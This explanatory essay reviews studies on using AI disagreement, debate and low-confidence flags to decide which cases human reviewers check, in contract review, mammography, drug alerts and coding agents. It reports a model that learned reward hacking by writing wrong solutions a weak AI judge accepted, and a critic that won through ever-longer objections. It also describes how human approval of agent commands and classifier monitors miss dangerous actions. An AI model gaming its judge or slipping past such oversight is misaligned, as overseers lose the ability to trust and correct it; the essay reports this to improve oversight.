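Debate works only if true arguments persuade people more than false ones do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their own answers, AI arguments for the truth and for falsehood were equally persuasive. Arguments for falsehood were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

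In the COVID-19 study, correct advice was more persuasive than wrong advice, but not by a reassuring margin. A single adviser who was right changed the minds of 75% of the people who had started out wrong, while one who was wrong changed the minds of 51% of those who had started out right. That gives a d′ of about 0.65, similar to that of the invented reviewer who saw only one answer. At those rates, an AI critic whose objections are usually wrong, like the lawyer's second model, could do a lot of damage by talking people out of correct answers.

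Hearing both sides seems to protect judges with low confidence from being talked out of right answers. Among judges in the COVID-19 study who began with low confidence, those with a single adviser abandoned 41% of their right answers (11 of 27), and those with a debate abandoned 12% (2 of 17). The samples are small, but the difference is significant. A critique without a reply doesn't offer the same protection, so if the lawyer's screen shows an objection, it should also show the main model's reasons for its answer.

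Two-sided arguments can fail if one side learns to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model increasingly learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early trials with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer.

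People may have the same weakness, since longer explanations made participants more confident in AI answers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. A company that trained its critic on how often reviewers accepted its objections could end up with a critic that also persuades them to reject right answers. Rewarding the critic only for objections that turn out to be correct would be safer.

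## Using dissent to choose which cases people review

Dissent can be useful even if the reviewer never sees it. A service can use disagreement between models, or a model's low confidence, to decide which cases a person reviews and which go out unchecked. The reviewer may see the objection along with the case, or only the case.

Such a filter has a yield, which is the share of selected cases that are wrong, and a coverage, which is the share of all wrong cases that it selects. In the lawyer's example, dissent has a yield of 25% and a coverage of 60%. Yield is easy to measure because people check the selected cases anyway. Measuring coverage also requires someone to check cases that the filter didn't select.

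### What a low-confidence filter finds

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) describes how GPT-5 helped build an answer key for a test of AI systems that extract information from clinical trial protocols. For each item, GPT-5 compared three candidate answers, one from a person and two from other models, then gave a final answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. People checked the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and upheld 35. They also checked 24 answers drawn at random from the rest and upheld all of them.

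The filter therefore yielded 5 corrections in 40 checks, or 12.5%. With so few checks, the true yield could plausibly be between 4% and 27%.

The 24 random checks found no errors, but they are weak evidence that reviewing low-confidence answers catches most mistakes. If *n* random checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 24 checks, that is 12.5%, the same as the error rate found among the low-confidence answers. Even if GPT-5's confidence had nothing to do with its mistakes, all five mistakes found would have been among the 40 low-confidence answers about 9% of the time. The filter probably works, but ruling out an error rate above 1% in the other answers would take about 300 checks with no mistakes. Babaeipour and colleagues estimate that their answer key is about as accurate as one made entirely by hand, but 64 checks are too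 few to establish that.

### Whether people can fix what the filter finds

Sending the AI's likely errors to a person helps only if the person does better than the AI on those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small model, with 420 laypeople on questions covering science, long texts, web research and whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The study then picked out the questions on which the model was least confident.

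The model was right on 37.7% of the 122 low-confidence test questions, compared with 68.9% of all the test questions, so low confidence was a good sign of error overall. But people also did worse on the low-confidence questions, with their accuracy falling from 43.5% to 28.4%. Low confidence was not a good sign of error on the questions about suspicious behaviour, where the model was right on 14 of the 17 it was least sure about.

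People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Picking out exactly those questions and using the human answers would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. Choosing questions by confidence raised it to 69.3%. A lawyer reviewing contracts would presumably know more than these participants, but would also be working with a stronger model.

Xu and colleagues then tried two ways of helping people with the low-confidence questions. In the first, they showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right but only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers attribute this difference to overreliance, but people did no worse with the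 suggestions than without them on questions the model got wrong, so seeing the right answer may simply help more than seeing a wrong one. There were also signs that participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

The other method split each question into about nine parts. People answered the parts on which the model was less than 80% confident, and the model assembled a final answer. This avoided the lopsided pattern, but accuracy was only 26.3%, slightly lower than when people worked alone. Every answer about suspicious behaviour was wrong. The model had split up the content of the conversations, such as gardening advice, and included no part about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. On the remaining questions, splitting raised accuracy from about 25% to 31%. The method can work, but a reviewer who sees only the parts a model has chosen can't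 correct an error in a part the model left out.

### When dissent exposes the person's mistakes

Models can also pick out human decisions that deserve a second look. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) studied six reviews of software engineering research, for which people and models separately decided which of 1,044 papers were relevant. The researchers then examined the cases where a model had disagreed with the human decision.

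The researchers listed 108 disagreements and traced most of them to the models, which often inferred a topic that wasn't there or gave too much weight to a side issue. They classed five as human errors, though one was doubtful. In the other four, people had missed a relevant paper and changed their minds after reading a model's reasons. Two people had overlooked one of these papers even though it was mainly about the review's subject, time pressure in a software team.

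Four papers is a small number from 108 disagreements, but the six reviews included only about 130 papers in total, and a missing study can matter. The true number of human errors may be higher, because the researchers were judging their own decisions and never rechecked papers that they and the models had both rejected.

One poor model can add many unnecessary cases to a system like this. In one of the six reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any mention of industry as a sign that a study took place in the software industry. If the researchers had kept every paper that either of two models accepted, they would have kept 228 of the 445 papers, while the human reviewer kept 33. They instead required three models to agree, which left 43.

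### Two readers and an arbiter

Breast screening provides much larger samples. In many programmes, two people read each mammogram separately. When they disagree about whether to call the woman back for tests, they discuss the case or pass it to others, a step called consensus or arbitration.

A second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 women in the Netherlands. The second readers called back 612 women whom the first readers would have cleared. Of these, 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

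Arbitration can remove many of the false alarms. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women in Norway. Radiologists disagreed about 35,818 of them. After discussion, they called back 8,810 of these women and did not call back the other 27,008. Of those called back, 697 (about 7.9%) had cancer. A single reader could have missed these cases, which made up 23% of all the cancers found at that screening.

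Among the dismissed women, doctors diagnosed 97 cancers before the next screening and 243 during it, or about 1.3%. Some of those cancers may not have been visible the first time, but the radiologists were clearly judging the disputed cases well rather than just calling back a fixed share of them.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second human reader's decisions with a Google model's on past mammograms from 45,602 women in the UK's National Health Service. Twenty-two human readers, working in pairs, settled the cases that needed arbitration. The AI halved the number of ordinary human readings but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Total reading time would fall by about 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. In another simulation, reported in *Diagnostic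 accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, arbitrations rose by 60% and the time saving was 32%.

The final decisions were about as accurate as those made with two human readers. Arbitration cut the number of women called back unnecessarily from about 5,300 to 1,400. But the arbitrators also overruled the AI's recommendation to call back 93 women who turned out to have cancer. For 80 of them, the cancer was found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening, so accepting the AI's dissent might have led to earlier treatment.

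The readers sometimes had good reason to doubt the AI. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer but still failed to persuade the readers.

A German system prompts radiologists to reconsider much less often. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" that shows an alert only when a radiologist has judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the AI rates it highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. Alerts appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women screened with the system, fewer than 1%. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11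 alerts shown. These diagnoses were 12% of all the cancers found in the group.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with AI support found 17.6% more cancers than screening without it, and did not call back more women. This is some of the best evidence that AI dissent can increase corrective overrides in real work, although here radiologists are overriding their own first judgment. The evidence isn't conclusive, because radiologists chose when to use the system and the company that makes it took part in the study. The figures also exclude any cancers among the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected.

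### How reviewers learn to dismiss flags

Hospital software that warns doctors about prescriptions has a much worse record. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions.

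Many of these overrides were reasonable. Pharmacists at the teaching hospital recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. An override also doesn't always mean that the doctor ignored the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of alerts, and the reason they gave most often was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. But across the 23 studies, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, so at some hospitals doctors often dismissed warnings they should have followed.

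People can learn to dismiss even a good filter's warnings if the errors it looks for are rare. Suppose a filter flags 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones, and one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Fewer than 2% of the flags are correct, and about 40% of reviewers will see no real danger in their first 50 flags. By then, they have learned that dismissing a flag without reading it saves time and almost never does harm, but the habit also makes them miss the rare correct flag.

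The number of flags matters too. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when there were more alerts per visit. It also describes a hospital where each patient's stay generated an average of 48 alerts, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. The hospital redesigned the system to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted it more readily.

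Low yield alone doesn't explain why people dismiss flags. In Norway, the radiologists found cancer at that screening in only about 2% of the women they had disagreed about, yet they judged those cases well. A likely reason is that arbitration is a separate task in which the reviewers' job is to settle the disagreement. A drug alert, by contrast, interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to prescribe, and a lawyer who must dismiss an objection to approve an answer is in much the same position.

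### Approving an AI agent's actions

Users of AI agents are in this position many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless.

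Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the difference, though people who got through more requests may have been less careful from the start.

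An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so they would have added very little as a second check. Anthropic was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so real users may be more careful. Real users do seem to read some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, although a person can reject a plan just because they prefer a different one.

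A service can reduce the number of flags by checking them before a person sees them, but it will miss more errors. Anthropic tested a version of its classifier whose quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecked each flag, which reduced false flags to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised misses to 17% of dangerous ones. The miss rates are estimated from only 52 real cases.

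Disagreement can also be too common to save much work. In *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, Wawer and Chudziak had five copies of one model judge 600 social media posts, giving each copy a different priority, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The copies disagreed on 446 posts (74%), all of which the system would send to a person. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary posts, because the researchers deliberately included many posts that divided people. The copies tended to disagree on the same posts as people did, but the researchers did not test whether human review led to better moderation.

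### Measuring the decisions

Intelligence work with AI has the same gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 studies, most of them about using AI to gather and analyse publicly available information. None measured whether AI support made people's decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated. Several recommend that a person review the AI's work, but none of the studies on AI agents tested whether this review worked. The researchers selected the studies by hand, so they may have missed some that measured or tested these effects.

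A service that uses dissent to choose cases could measure its own results. It could send reviewers a random sample of undisputed cases, as Babaeipour and colleagues did. If the sample was large enough, this would show how many errors the filter misses. The service could also plant a few known errors in the queue, as Anthropic did, to see whether reviewers were still reading what they approved.
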